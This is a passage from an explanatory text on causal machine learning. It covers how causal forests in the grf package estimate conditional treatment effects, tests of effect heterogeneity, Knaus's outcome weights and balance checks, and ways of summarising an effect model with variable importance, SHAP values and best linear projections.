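5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new subsample for each tree. The default is 2,000 trees.
6. For the covariate profile of interest, count how often each person shares a leaf with it, and turn the counts into weights.
7. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals using those weights. The slope is the CATE.

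The first step, residualising, matters a great deal when there is confounding. In simulations with 1,600 people, ten covariates, confounding and varying effects, Athey and colleagues found that it cut the mean squared error from 0.151 to 0.062. Without confounding, it made almost no difference.

By default, grf predicts each person's treatment and outcome using only the trees grown without that person. These out-of-bag predictions take less computing than cross-fitting with folds. Athey and colleagues suggest folds for analysts who want results that the theory covers exactly, and folds were necessary to remove bias in the simulations in *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024). Analysts can give grf their own cross-fitted predictions, and a reviewer can see from the code whether they did.

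In the third step, the algorithm scores each possible split by

n₁ × n₂ × (effect₁ − effect₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on the two sides. Suppose 200 jobseekers reach a branch of the tree. Splitting them by place gives two groups of 100, with estimated effects of $1,000 and $3,000. Splitting them by age gives groups of 40 and 160, with estimated effects of $400 and $2,400. The difference is $2,000 either way, but place wins because 100 × 100 is more than 40 × 160. Estimating both effects afresh for every possible split would be slow, so grf estimates the effect once for all 200 people and approximates the rest. The search is still greedy, so it can miss two covariates that matter only in combination.

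### Honesty

Picking the largest difference also favours differences that arose by luck. Suppose the course has the same effect on everybody, and the algorithm compares 20 unrelated splits, where each estimated difference has a standard error of $1,000. There is a 61% chance that at least one split will show a difference of more than $2,000. A tree that estimated its effects from the same people used to choose the split would show that difference as if it were real.

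Wager and Athey therefore require trees to be honest. An honest tree uses each person's outcome either to choose the splits or to estimate the effects in the leaves, but not both. The people used to estimate effects did not influence the splits, so there is no reason to expect the same chance difference among them. Each tree divides its subsample anew, so each person's outcome helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

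Honesty reduces the data each tree can use to choose its splits, which can be a problem in small studies. With 400 people, each tree has only 100 for this step. grf-labs, the group that maintains the software, warns that this may be too few and suggests using more of the subsample for splitting or turning honesty off. Without honesty, the theoretical guarantees described below no longer hold. A reviewer should check the code for the honesty setting, because the fitted trees look much the same either way.

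### The local regression

Suppose a forest has ten trees. In four of them, the profile of interest falls into a leaf with Anna and Ben, in three with Anna, Ben and Carla, and in three with Anna, Carla and Dev. Each tree divides a weight of 1 equally among the people in the leaf, and the forest averages these weights over the trees. Anna's weight is

(4 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.4

and the others get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate is then

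CATE = sum of (weight × treatment residual × outcome residual) / sum of (weight × treatment residual²)

Anna and Carla took the course, Ben and Dev did not, and all four had a propensity score of 0.5. Their outcome residuals are in thousands of dollars.

| Person | Weight | Treatment residual | Outcome residual | Term in the top sum | Term in the bottom sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
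| Ben | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Carla | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Dev | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.65 | 0.250 |

The estimated effect is 0.65/0.25 = 2.6, or $2,600. The trees contribute only the weights, so grf-labs calls it inappropriate to ask for the predictions of individual trees. Someone who read one tree would learn how that tree groups people, but not how the forest reached $2,600.

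*Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes* (Knaus, 2024) gives this formula but notes that grf also includes a constant in the regression. This has the same effect as first subtracting the weighted means, which are 0.1 for the treatment residuals and 0.7 for the outcome residuals. The estimate becomes 0.58/0.24, or about 2.42. A reviewer who left out the constant would get 2.6 and might wrongly suspect a mistake.

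### Which formula grf uses for which estimate

Rehill and Biddle instead describe the last step as estimating the CATE with a weighted average of doubly robust scores, where the forest supplies the weights. grf-labs' *grf guide* confirms Knaus's description. The software uses the weighted residual regression for CATEs and doubly robust scores for the ATE and other summaries. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) also describes the CATE estimate as a local regression coefficient.

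The two formulas agree in the example with four people, apart from the constant, because everybody has a propensity of 0.5. They can disagree when propensities differ. In the example with 2,000 jobseekers, the course was worth $1,000 in the city and $3,000 in the countryside, where fewer people took it. If the forest fails to separate the two places and gives everybody the same weight, the local regression gives $1,529, even with perfect nuisance models. This is the same misleading figure as the least squares equation gave, and for the same reason. An average of doubly robust scores gives $2,000.

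People with extreme propensity scores can dominate a doubly robust average but barely affect a local regression, so their CATE estimates may describe their neighbours instead. The mean of the CATE estimates is also not the best estimate of the ATE because, as grf-labs explains, the errors in the separate estimates are too large and don't cancel out. If that mean is far from the doubly robust average, the forest may have averaged together people who differ in both propensity and effect.

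The analyst also has to choose which average to report. *Get doubly robust estimates of average treatment effects*, an entry in the grf software's manual, lists four: the average for everybody (the ATE), for the treated, for the untreated, and an overlap-weighted average that gives most weight to people whose propensity is near 0.5. For the jobseekers these are $2,000, $1,333, $2,286 and $1,529. The manual recommends the overlap-weighted average when overlap is poor, but this is a different quantity from the ATE. A single word in the code determines which of the four the software returns.

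### What the theorems guarantee

Wager and Athey prove that the CATE estimate for a given profile approaches the true value as the data grow, and that its errors become approximately normal and centred on zero. They also prove that an analyst can estimate the size of those errors and so construct confidence intervals. Athey and colleagues extend these results to the broader family of forests in grf.

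The theorems rest on assumptions about the data and the algorithm. The data must satisfy unconfoundedness and overlap, people must be independent of each other, and average outcomes must change smoothly with the covariates. The trees must be honest, every split must leave a minimum share of people on each side, and every covariate must have some chance of being used at each split. The subsamples must grow more slowly than the data, so that each tree uses a shrinking share of the people, whereas grf by default uses half of them at any sample size.

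These guarantees allow estimates to converge very slowly. With ten covariates and the most favourable tree settings that Wager and Athey's theorem allows, each subsample must contain more than about N^0.986 people. The variance of an estimate is roughly proportional to the subsample size divided by N, so quadrupling the data would reduce the standard error by only about 1%, but would halve that of a typical ATE. Forests do much better in practice, and Wager and Athey think a stronger theorem is plausible when only a few covariates matter. But proving that an estimate eventually reaches the truth gives very little information about how close it is with 10,000 people.

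The guarantee is also pointwise, so it covers one profile chosen in advance. If an analyst calculates 95% intervals for 1,000 profiles and reports the one with the largest effect, the theorem doesn't establish how often that interval will contain the true effect. Athey and colleagues explain that the intervals reflect only sampling variation, not bias, and are valid only if the forest's settings keep the bias small by comparison.

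### Accuracy with 10,000 people

Wager and Athey tested an early version of the forest on simulated randomized experiments with 10,000 people each. The true effect depended on only two covariates and rose steeply from almost zero to about 4 where both were high. They compared the forest with a simpler method that matches each profile with its ten nearest treated and ten nearest untreated neighbours.

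| Covariates | Forest: mean squared error | Forest: 95% intervals containing the true effect | Neighbours: mean squared error | Neighbours: 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 94% | 0.20 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.21 | 93% |
| 6 | 0.02 | 79% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 73% | 0.29 | 90% |

The forest's mean squared error was about a tenth of the other method's, but with eight covariates more than a quarter of its confidence intervals did not contain the true effect. Wager and Athey attribute this mostly to bias. A forest averages over neighbours, so it flattens peaks, especially at the edge of the data, where all the neighbours are on one side. In this simulation it underestimated the effect for the people who benefited most.

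The steep peak makes this a hard case. In another of their simulations, with a gentler peak and 5,000 people, 90% of the intervals contained the true effect even with eight covariates. An analyst with real data doesn't know which simulation her data resemble, so it seems safest to treat the width of the interval for a single profile as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Testing whether the variation is real

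A forest will usually return a range of estimates even if the true effect is the same for everyone, so a histogram of estimated CATEs is not evidence that effects vary. The most direct test is to fit the forest on half the people and check it on the other half. The analyst predicts an effect for each person in the second half, groups these people by predicted effect, and uses doubly robust scores to estimate the average effect in each group. If the forest has found real variation, the averages should tend to rise from the lowest group to the highest.

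grf-labs warns that using out-of-bag predictions instead of splitting the data can make the group with high predictions appear to benefit less than the group with low ones. This can happen even though no tree behind a person's prediction used that person's data. For example, if a forest's trees never split, its prediction for each person is the average effect among everybody else. Leaving out somebody with an unusually high score lowers that average, so the people with the highest scores get the lowest predictions.

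The calibration test in grf condenses the comparison into a regression:

outcome residual = a × (mean predicted effect × treatment residual) + b × (difference from the mean prediction × treatment residual) + error

If a is close to 1, the forest has the average effect about right. If b is close to 1, the effects vary about as much as the forest predicts. If b is clearly above zero, there is evidence that the effects vary to some extent. Suppose the forest predicts $1,000 for half the people and $3,000 for the other half, but the true effects are $1,600 and $2,400. Then b is 0.4, because the true gap is 40% of the predicted one. The forest has ranked the groups correctly but exaggerated the difference. The software runs this test on out-of-bag predictions by default, so running it on a separate half of the data gives firmer evidence.

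A rank-weighted average treatment effect tests only how the forest ranks people. The analyst orders people from the highest predicted effect to the lowest and, for each share q of the population, estimates how much larger the average effect is among the top q than among everybody. The curve of these differences is called the targeting operator characteristic, and a common summary is the area under it. For the jobseekers, a ranking that put everybody in the countryside first would give a difference of $1,000 for any q up to a half. The difference would then fall to zero as q approached 1, and the area would be about $693. A random ranking has an expected area of zero, and so does any ranking if the effect is the same for everybody. grf-labs describes a simple t-test of whether the area differs from zero.

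The guide applies this to a randomised trial of financial education, with about 17,000 students in 850 Brazilian high schools. The programme raised financial proficiency by an average of 4.35 points (standard error 0.52). The forest's estimates varied somewhat around this average, but the test of its ranking gave a p-value of 0.65, so there was no evidence that the forest could identify the students who gained most.

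The effect may still have varied between students. When grf-labs ranked students by an index of financial autonomy, the fifth with the lowest index scores gained about 1.1 points more than average, and the confidence interval excluded zero. In a regression of the doubly robust scores on four covariates, the same index had a p-value of 0.0099. However, the forest had 13 covariates, and grf-labs says it looked at this index partly because of a ranking of covariate importance from the same data. Even if none of 13 unrelated covariates mattered, there would be a 12% chance of at least one p-value below 0.01. The finding is a good hypothesis for the next trial, but weak grounds for deciding which students to teach.

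None of these tests can distinguish variation in the effect from variation in confounding. Suppose a course has no effect, but motivated people are more likely to enrol, so trainees look $1,000 better off in the city and $3,000 better off in the countryside. Both halves of the data contain the same pattern, so a forest that found it in one half would pass all three tests in the other. Imbens and Xu could tell that their causal forest had exaggerated the variation among the supported-work trainees only because they also had the experimental controls.

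## Tracing an estimate back to the observations

An analyst can know every step of double machine learning, and test both nuisance models on held-out people, without knowing how much any one person's earnings count in the final estimate. Knaus therefore calls causal machine learning estimators a "grey box". Their steps are transparent and theorists understand their properties, but the usual output doesn't show how those steps together turned a particular sample into an estimate.

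His remedy is to calculate the outcome weights, which are the numbers ω₁, ω₂ and so on for which

estimate = ω₁Y₁ + ω₂Y₂ + … + ω_N Y_N

Here Y₁ is the first person's observed outcome, Y₂ the second person's, and N the number of people. The weights reproduce the estimate exactly, whether or not the causal assumptions hold. (The 74% weight on city people in the jobseeker regression was different, because it multiplied an effect that nobody observes.)

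### Four people and two estimators

Two people took a training course and two did not. Each year of work experience adds $3,000 to earnings, and the course adds $2,000.

| Person | Took the course | Years of experience | Earnings | Weight in the difference in means | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | Yes | 3 | $11,000 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Farid | Yes | 5 | $17,000 | 1/2 | 0 |
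| Grace | No | 1 | $3,000 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Hugo | No | 3 | $9,000 | −1/2 | −1 |

The difference in mean earnings is $8,000. Applying the same weights to experience gives a two-year gap between the groups, which accounts for $6,000 of the difference. A regression that includes experience gives the correct $2,000. Its weights remove the gap in experience by comparing Ella with Hugo and giving half the sample zero weight, so the estimated effect would still be $2,000 if Farid had earned $100,000.

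The fitted equation, earnings = $3,000 × experience + $2,000 × trained, matches all four people exactly and is easy to read, but readers can't tell from it that the second coefficient depends on two people. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta, 2021) studies such weights for ordinary regression, and Knaus extends the idea to machine learning.

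### Deriving the weights

Knaus's method covers any estimator that solves an equation of the form

average of (Ỹ − τD̃)Z̃ = 0

where τ is the estimated effect. Ỹ, D̃ and Z̃ are numbers calculated for each person, which he calls the pseudo-outcome, pseudo-treatment and pseudo-instrument. In the residual version of double machine learning, Ỹ is the outcome residual, and D̃ and Z̃ are both the treatment residual. Solving for τ gives

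τ = Z̃′Ỹ / Z̃′D̃

where Z̃′Ỹ means multiplying the two lists person by person and adding up the results. The remaining task is to find a matrix T that turns the observed outcomes into pseudo-outcomes, so that Ỹ = TY. Substituting this in gives

τ = (Z̃′T / Z̃′D̃) Y

and the expression in brackets is the list of weights.

For the residual method, T is I − S, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves outcomes unchanged, and S is the matrix that turns outcomes into predictions, with one row for each person. In the four-person example, a straight line predicts treatment from experience as 0.5 for Ella, 1 for Farid, 0 for Grace and 0.5 for Hugo. The treatment residuals are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, and their squares sum to 0.5. Dividing the residuals by this sum gives the weights 1, 0, 0 and −1. Farid and Grace get zero weight because the treatment model predicts their treatment perfectly. Subtracting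 the outcome predictions doesn't change the weights here, because the treatment residuals are uncorrelated with experience.

A causal forest fits the same form once Z̃ also includes the forest's weights for the profile of interest. For the doubly robust estimator, Ỹ is the score Γ, and D̃ and Z̃ are both 1. Knaus derives new formulas for six machine learning estimators and recovers known ones for eight others, including the difference in means.

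### Which learners have outcome weights

T exists only if the outcome model is a smoother, meaning that each of its predictions is a weighted sum of observed outcomes. A regression tree is a smoother because it predicts the average outcome in a leaf, and a random forest is one because it averages trees. Least squares, ridge regression, kernel regression and boosted trees are also smoothers.

The lasso does not produce estimates that are weighted sums of the outcomes. With a single covariate, it moves the least squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount that isn't a multiple of anyone's outcome. Post-lasso avoids this problem by using the lasso only to choose covariates and then fitting them by least squares. Logistic regression has the problem too, because its predictions are a curved function of the covariates that no weighted sum of outcomes reproduces.

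Neural networks are a less settled case. Knaus excludes many of them, while Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, count many implementations as smoothers. An analyst who uses one would have to show that her network has such weights.

The restriction applies only to the outcome model, so she can predict the treatment with any method. But she may have to choose between the learner that predicts outcomes best and one whose influence on the estimate she can trace.

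In 2024 Knaus could not extract weights from DoubleML, a standard package for double machine learning, because it gave no access to the matrix S. The development version of *OutcomeWeights*, a package by Knaus and Pfleiderer, now includes a function for DoubleML results and another for XGBoost's boosted trees.

### Checking covariate balance

Analysts use the weights mainly to check balance, by applying them to each covariate and seeing whether the treated and untreated averages match. They usually divide any remaining gap by the covariate's standard deviation, so that they can compare the gap in age with the gap in income.

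Knaus (2018), in *A Double Machine Learning Approach to Estimate the Effects of Musical Practice*, traced estimates back to the observations in a study of 6,898 German ninth-graders. The data supplied 10,066 possible controls, including squares, interactions and similar terms. Post-lasso selected fewer than ten of them for each nuisance model, on top of 19 that were always included. Although so few were selected, adjustment reduced the largest gap in any variable between students who played music and those who didn't from 32.7% of a standard deviation to 8.0%. Before adjustment, 5.2% of the variables had gaps above 10%, and none did afterwards.

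Knaus later checked four estimators on the 401(k) data. All of them balanced the covariates, including income, which had been far out of balance. Five folds gave better balance than two, and ten gave no further improvement. An analyst can therefore use covariate balance to choose the number of folds before looking at the estimated effect, which makes it harder to pick the number that gives the answer she wants.

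The check is more revealing for a causal forest, because each person's CATE estimate has its own set of weights. Knaus calculated all 9,915 sets. With grf's default settings, the gaps frequently exceeded 10% of a standard deviation and some exceeded 20%. When he let the software tune the forest's settings, all the gaps were about 10% or less. The estimated effects on net assets ranged from −$21,000 to $78,000 with the default forest and from $8,000 to $23,000 with the tuned one. The imbalance gives readers a reason to distrust the −$21,000 estimate even if they have no prior beliefs about the effect.

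The analyst can also compare the weighted covariate averages with the profile itself, because good balance does not show that a CATE estimate describes people who resemble the profile. A forest that gave everybody equal weight could balance the covariates very well, but it would return the same estimate for every profile. If the profile is a 25-year-old and the weighted average age is 41 in both groups, the estimate mostly describes people unlike that profile.

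Checking only that averages are balanced can also miss confounding that depends on the shape of a relationship. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) tests this with simulated data on 1,200 people, in which the analyst sees only transformed versions of four confounders. Weighting by propensity scores from a conventional parametric model appeared to balance the observed covariates well but left the true confounders unbalanced, and the resulting estimate had a large bias. Across the methods compared, bias closely tracked balance on the true confounders but not on the observed covariates. Checking balance on the squares and interactions of covariates, as the music study did, reduces this risk.

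A gap in a covariate also matters only as much as the covariate affects the outcome. *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies* highlights the prognostic score, the outcome expected from a person's covariates, because imbalance in it can directly bias the estimate. In the four-person example, the two-year gap in experience makes a $6,000 difference in earnings, but a two-year gap in something irrelevant to earnings would make no difference.

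Balance checks don't cover variables that nobody recorded. Even if Ella is more ambitious than Hugo, the regression weights are still 1 and −1 and experience is still balanced. Knaus names unobserved personality traits and the lack of good measures of early ability as the most likely remaining threats to the music study. The check also wouldn't reveal a bad control. An analyst who adjusts for the caseworker's rating would find it well balanced, even though balancing it causes the error.

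### Weights that do not sum to one

In both columns of the four-person table, the treated weights sum to one and the untreated weights sum to minus one. Many standard implementations of causal machine learning don't have this property, even though it seems a minimal requirement for comparing two groups.

It fails, for example, when the outcome model is a tree that puts Farid in one leaf and everyone else in another, and the treatment model predicts 0.5 for everyone. (Four people are too few for cross-fitting.) The weights are then 2/3 for Ella, 0 for Farid, and −1/3 each for Grace and Hugo. Because the treated weights sum to only 2/3, outcomes of $1,000 for the untrained and $2,000 for the trained would give an estimated effect of $667 instead of $1,000. The outcome tree's predictions include part of the effect, and the treatment model makes no matching adjustment. If the same tree also predicts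 the treatment, the weights become 1, 0, −1/2 and −1/2, and the estimate is $1,000.

Knaus proves more generally that, in the partially linear model and in causal forests, the treated weights sum to one if the matrix that predicts the outcomes also predicts the treatment. Analysts rarely use the same matrix for both, because a main attraction of double machine learning is that each nuisance model can be different. The doubly robust estimator's weights normally sum correctly, whatever the propensity scores, if its outcome models are fitted separately to the treated and the untreated and the weights behind each prediction sum to one. Boosted trees can violate the last condition. The doubly robust estimator in grf is also an exception, because it builds its scores from the forest's CATE estimates.

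He tested ten implementations on 100 resampled versions of the 401(k) data, replacing the real outcome with exactly 1 for the untreated and 2 for the treated. The outcome had no noise and the effect did not vary, so a perfect estimator would always return 1. Only the doubly robust estimator with random forests did so every time. Causal and instrumental forests returned effects between 0.93 and 1.01, which an analyst could mistake for slight variation between people. One estimator that combined an instrument with boosted trees returned effects from −16 to 55.

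Economists disagree about how much it matters whether the weights sum correctly. Correct sums are useful in practice because adding a constant to everybody's outcome then leaves the estimate unchanged, and adding $1,000 to only the treated outcomes raises the estimate by exactly $1,000. But Knaus cites work on other estimators that questions whether analysts should insist on this property, and he leaves open whether enforcing it would make causal machine learning more accurate. Using one matrix for both predictions might also make the treatment model worse.

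The size of the deviation from one seems a better guide than the principle. With the real 401(k) outcomes, the sums for average effects were within 0.005 of one, which would change a constant effect of $9,000 by at most $45. The sums ranged from 0.98 to 1.02 for the default forest and from 0.995 to 1.005 for the tuned one. These deviations are trivial compared with the default forest's imbalance, but a result like the −16 would be a good reason to abandon an estimator.

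### Negative weights and extrapolation

A treated person can also have a negative weight, so that higher earnings for her reduce the estimated effect of the course. Take two trained people with five and seven years of experience and two untrained people with one and three. The regression weights are 1.5 and −0.5 for the trained people and 0.5 and −1.5 for the untrained people. With these weights, average experience is four years in both groups, although nobody has four years. The regression extends a line through the trained people down to four years and a line through the untrained people up to four years, and compares them there.

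This works if the lines are really straight. Suppose instead that each year of experience adds $1,000 up to the fifth year and nothing afterwards, and that the course has no effect. The trained people both earn $5,000 and the untrained earn $1,000 and $3,000, so the estimate is

1.5 × $5,000 − 0.5 × $5,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 − 1.5 × $3,000 = $1,000

The weighted groups are perfectly balanced on experience, but the whole estimate is an artefact of fitting a straight line. The negative weight is the warning sign. Arbour and colleagues summarise such weights with a measure called negative influence, the share of the total absolute weight that falls on people with negative weights when estimating one group's mean outcome. Here it is 0.5/2, or 25%, for each group.

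Methods that rule out negative weights, such as inverse propensity weighting, limit extrapolation but may leave the covariates less balanced. The doubly robust estimator can have negative weights even if both of its components have none. Arbour and colleagues propose gradually increasing the penalty on negative weights and reporting how the estimate, the balance and the negative influence change.

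They applied this to a trial that compared methadone with buprenorphine for opioid addiction in 1,271 people. They wanted to estimate the difference in relapse between the two drugs for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use, a group with few members in the trial. Without the penalty, the estimate matched the one from linear regression. As the penalty grew, the estimate moved towards zero and in some versions changed sign, while balance got worse. The data are evidently not enough to determine the difference for these women without relying on the linear model, and Arbour and colleagues advise caution about any single estimate.

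### When weighting and regression coincide

Knaus turns regressions into weighting estimators. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse, writing estimators that combine an outcome model with balancing weights as regressions. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) explains that the traditional approach to weighting estimates propensity scores and takes their reciprocals, while the balancing approach looks directly for weights that make the covariates match.

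If the outcome model and the weights are both linear in the same features, the combined estimator gives exactly the same answer as a single linear regression. The coefficient on each feature is

(1 − a) × regularised coefficient + a × least squares coefficient

where a is the share of the gap in that feature that the weights close. For example, suppose untrained people average two years of experience and trainees four, and the weights raise the untrained average to 3.5. Then a is 0.75. If the regularised model values a year of experience at $2,000 and least squares values it at $3,000, the combined estimator uses $2,750.

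When the weights close every gap, a is 1 and the regularised model has no influence. Bruns-Smith and colleagues found this when they re-analysed LaLonde's data. Cross-validation, which chooses settings by their performance on held-out data, set the penalty on the weights to zero, and the result was ordinary least squares. A researcher could report a sophisticated machine learning estimate without realising that a plain regression gives the same number. If she knew the algorithm, she would know this could happen, but she would have to look at the fitted penalty to find out whether it had.

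Han and Ding (2026), in *Imputation is all you need*, show that an outcome model can contain propensity weights that nobody estimated. In the jobseeker example, half of those in the city and a tenth of those in the countryside took the course. An analyst could predict what everyone would earn after taking the course from the earnings of trained people in the same place. Each trained person in the city would then stand for two people, and each trained person in the countryside for ten. These weights are the reciprocals of the propensity scores, 0.5 and 0.1.

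With richer features, least squares fitted separately to each group still balances every feature exactly, and its weights approximate the reciprocals. Han and Ding prove that the bias is at most the sum, over the groups, of the error in approximating outcomes times the error in approximating the reciprocals. The estimator is therefore doubly robust even though it has no explicit treatment model. The proof requires fixed features and an exact least squares fit. The result may not hold under regularisation or early stopping, and it need not hold for an ordinary neural network or transformer, so an analyst using one of these still has good reason to model the treatment separately.

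### How the weights depend on the outcomes

The regression weights for Ella, Farid, Grace and Hugo depend only on their experience and on who took the course. An analyst can imagine different earnings for Farid and know that the estimate stays the same. She cannot know this with a forest or any other learner that uses the outcomes to decide how to group people.

The tree that put Farid in a leaf of his own shows how a change in one person's earnings can alter everyone's weight. Given the earnings in the table, separating Grace instead would have reduced the error by the same amount. If Grace had earned $4,000, the tree would have separated Farid, and the weights would have been 2/3, 0, −1/3 and −1/3. If she had earned $2,000, it would have separated her, and the weights would have been 1/3, 1/3, 0 and −2/3.

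This also means that an analyst can't calculate standard errors by treating the weights as fixed and adding up the uncertainty in each outcome. Knaus notes that existing methods of this kind require weights that are independent of the outcomes. Splitting the sample so that one group's data determine the weights for another group's outcomes might restore that independence, but he leaves this for future work. Until then, the analyst has to take the standard error from the theory of the estimator and use the weights to examine the estimate itself.

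## Reading the fitted effect model

Outcome weights show how much each person's outcome contributes to a single estimate. Officials usually want to know something broader, such as who gains most from a training course and why, which nobody can learn by looking through thousands of trees. Analysts therefore summarise the effect model, most often with variable importance, SHAP values, a best linear projection or a single tree. All four describe the fitted model, but not necessarily what would change the effect in the world.

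### One effect model summarised in four ways

Suppose the jobseekers' course is still worth $1,000 to everybody in the city and $3,000 on average in the countryside, but the rural gain is $4,000 for people under 30 and $2,000 for older people. Half the people in each place are under 30, and the effect model estimates all of these gains correctly.

Variable importance comes in two main kinds. One, used by the grf package, counts how often the forest's trees split on each covariate, with more weight on splits near the top of a tree. By default, it ignores splits below the fourth layer. Place would rank first here and age second, because splitting by place separates the effects more. The scores add up to one because they are shares of the weighted splits, and they have no meaning outside the forest.

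The other kind measures variation in the effect itself. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2022), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, define the importance of a covariate as the share of this variation that an analyst could no longer explain without it:

importance = (V − V₋) / V

V is the variance of the effect across people. V₋ is the variance of the average effect across groups of people who share all the other covariates. The four equally large groups of jobseekers have effects of 1, 1, 2 and 4 thousand dollars, so V is 1.5. Without age, the analyst knows only the averages for the two places, 1 and 3, whose variance is 1. The importance of age is therefore (1.5 − 1)/1.5, or 33%. Without place, she knows only the averages for the two age groups, 1.5 and 2.5, whose variance is 0.25, so the importance of place is 83%. The two figures add up to more than 100%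 because age matters only in the countryside, and both covariates are needed to explain that part of the variation.

SHAP values explain one person's estimate. Suppose a young rural jobseeker has an estimated gain of $4,000, which is $2,000 more than average. SHAP divides the difference between place and age. Learning only that the jobseeker is rural raises the expected gain from $2,000 to $3,000. Learning this when the jobseeker is already known to be young raises it from $2,500 to $4,000. Place gets the average of these two increases, $1,250, and age gets the remaining $750. With 33 covariates there are more than eight billion combinations, so software has to approximate the values or exploit the structure of the model. *B-SLIM* (2026) gives an exact formula for an effect model that is linear with interactions. The formula produces the same $1,250 and also divides it into $1,000 for place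 on its own and $250 for its interaction with age.

A best linear projection is a regression of the doubly robust scores on a few covariates. Here it would approach

effect = $500 + $2,000 × rural + $1,000 × young

as the data grew. The coefficients come with standard errors, and anyone who has studied regression can read them. But the equation is $500 out for all four groups, and it implies that young people in the city gain $1,000 more than older people there, when in fact they gain the same.

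A single tree does better in this case. It splits by place, then splits the rural group by age, and its three leaves reproduce every effect exactly. It would do worse if the effect rose smoothly with many covariates, because a tree that split once on each of ten covariates in every branch would already have 1,024 leaves.

| Summary | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Split counts | Which covariates did the forest use to group people? |
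| Variance-based importance | How much of the variation in the effect would be unexplained without this covariate? |
| SHAP values | Why is this person's estimate above or below the average? |
| Best linear projection | Does the effect tend to rise or fall with this covariate, and could that be chance? |
| Single tree | Which few groups gain most and least? |

### How far the importance measures can be trusted

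To find V₋, an analyst can drop a covariate and refit the forest, but if the covariate is a confounder, the refitted forest might no longer adjust for it. Bénard and Josse (2023), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, avoid this problem by keeping every covariate in the nuisance models and dropping one only from the effect forest. If the dropped covariate changes both the effect and the chance of treatment, they also add a correction. A forest refitted without place would otherwise return an average of about $1,529 for the jobseekers instead of $2,000, for the same reason that the least squares equation did.

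They compared their measure with split counts on simulated data for 3,000 people, using grf's default of 2,000 trees. They wrote the equations that generated the data, so the true importance of each variable is known.

| Covariate | Role in the simulation | True importance | Bénard and Josse's measure | Split count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the effect and the chance of treatment | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
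| 2 | Changes the effect | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Changes only the outcome | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Changes only the outcome | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 5 | None, but closely correlated with covariate 1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| 6 to 8 | None | 0 | 0.001 each | 0.02 each |

Three covariates that had no influence on the effect ranked higher by split count than one that did. The trees often split on covariate 5 as a stand-in for covariate 1. Covariates 3 and 4 had a complicated influence on the outcome that the nuisance model did not fully remove, and the forest fitted some of the remainder as variation in the effect. An analyst who saw only the ranking would have mistaken all three for effect modifiers, the covariates with which the size of the effect varies.

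The variance-based measure understates the importance of correlated covariates. If the data also recorded each jobseeker's distance from the nearest city, dropping either place or distance would lose almost nothing, so both could score close to zero even though either one alone would explain most of the variation. Hines and colleagues describe the opposite calculation, which keeps one covariate and drops all the others, but this can overstate the importance of correlated covariates. They also suggest grouping related covariates.

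Grouping covariates can greatly change how much of the variation in a treatment effect they appear to explain. Bénard and Josse analysed a survey experiment in which 13,198 Americans were asked about government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The outcome was whether they thought the government spent too much. Political views accounted for 18% of the variation in the effect of the wording and party for 9%, but the two together accounted for 51%. Education alone accounted for 2%, while a group of six related covariates, including education and the mother's education, accounted for 23%.

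All of these measures become unreliable when the effect barely varies. In a second simulation, where the effect's variance was only about 1% of the outcome's, a version of Hines and colleagues' estimator gave a "share" of 1.76 to the only covariate that mattered and between 0.57 and 1.65 to seven that did not. Bénard and Josse's measure gave 0.89 to the covariate that mattered and at most 0.13 to the others, though they chose the simulation, so it may favor their method. An analyst should therefore test whether the effect varies at all before ranking the covariates that might explain the variation.

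Refitting a forest for every covariate is slow, so *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (2024) proposes keeping the same model and replacing each covariate in turn with values that are plausible given the others. The variance-based measures are still worth some effort because analysts can compare them across different kinds of effect model, as *Targeted Learning on Variable Importance Measure for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2023) points out, whereas split counts exist only for trees.

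### Predicting the effect and changing it

Even a perfect ranking may not identify a cause. Suppose the rural courses work better only because their classes are smaller, and nobody recorded class size. Place will come first in every ranking. An official deciding where to offer the course can rely on that result, because the rural courses do help people more. But an official who wants to improve the city courses needs to know about class size, and class size won't appear in any summary of the effect model.

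The assumptions behind the effect estimates don't help with this, because unconfoundedness concerns who took the course, not who lives where. Rehill and Biddle give the example of an experiment that changes the school-leaving age. It could establish how much schooling raises earnings, but differences in that return between occupations would still be correlations, because the analysis doesn't adjust for how people came to be in those occupations. They add that a best linear projection could support a causal reading if its covariates were adequate controls for one another and the relationships were linear, though these are strong assumptions.

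Reading attributions as causal effects is a pervasive failure, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods such as SHAP. One of the review's examples from published papers is the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". An attribution cannot support that claim without a separate causal model of how the features arise.

The confusion is particularly easy with an effect model because its output is a causal effect. If the SHAP value for living in the countryside is $1,250, that feature accounts for $1,250 of the difference between the model's estimate for this jobseeker and its average estimate. This doesn't mean that moving to the countryside would raise a jobseeker's gain by that amount.

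### The return to a degree in Australia

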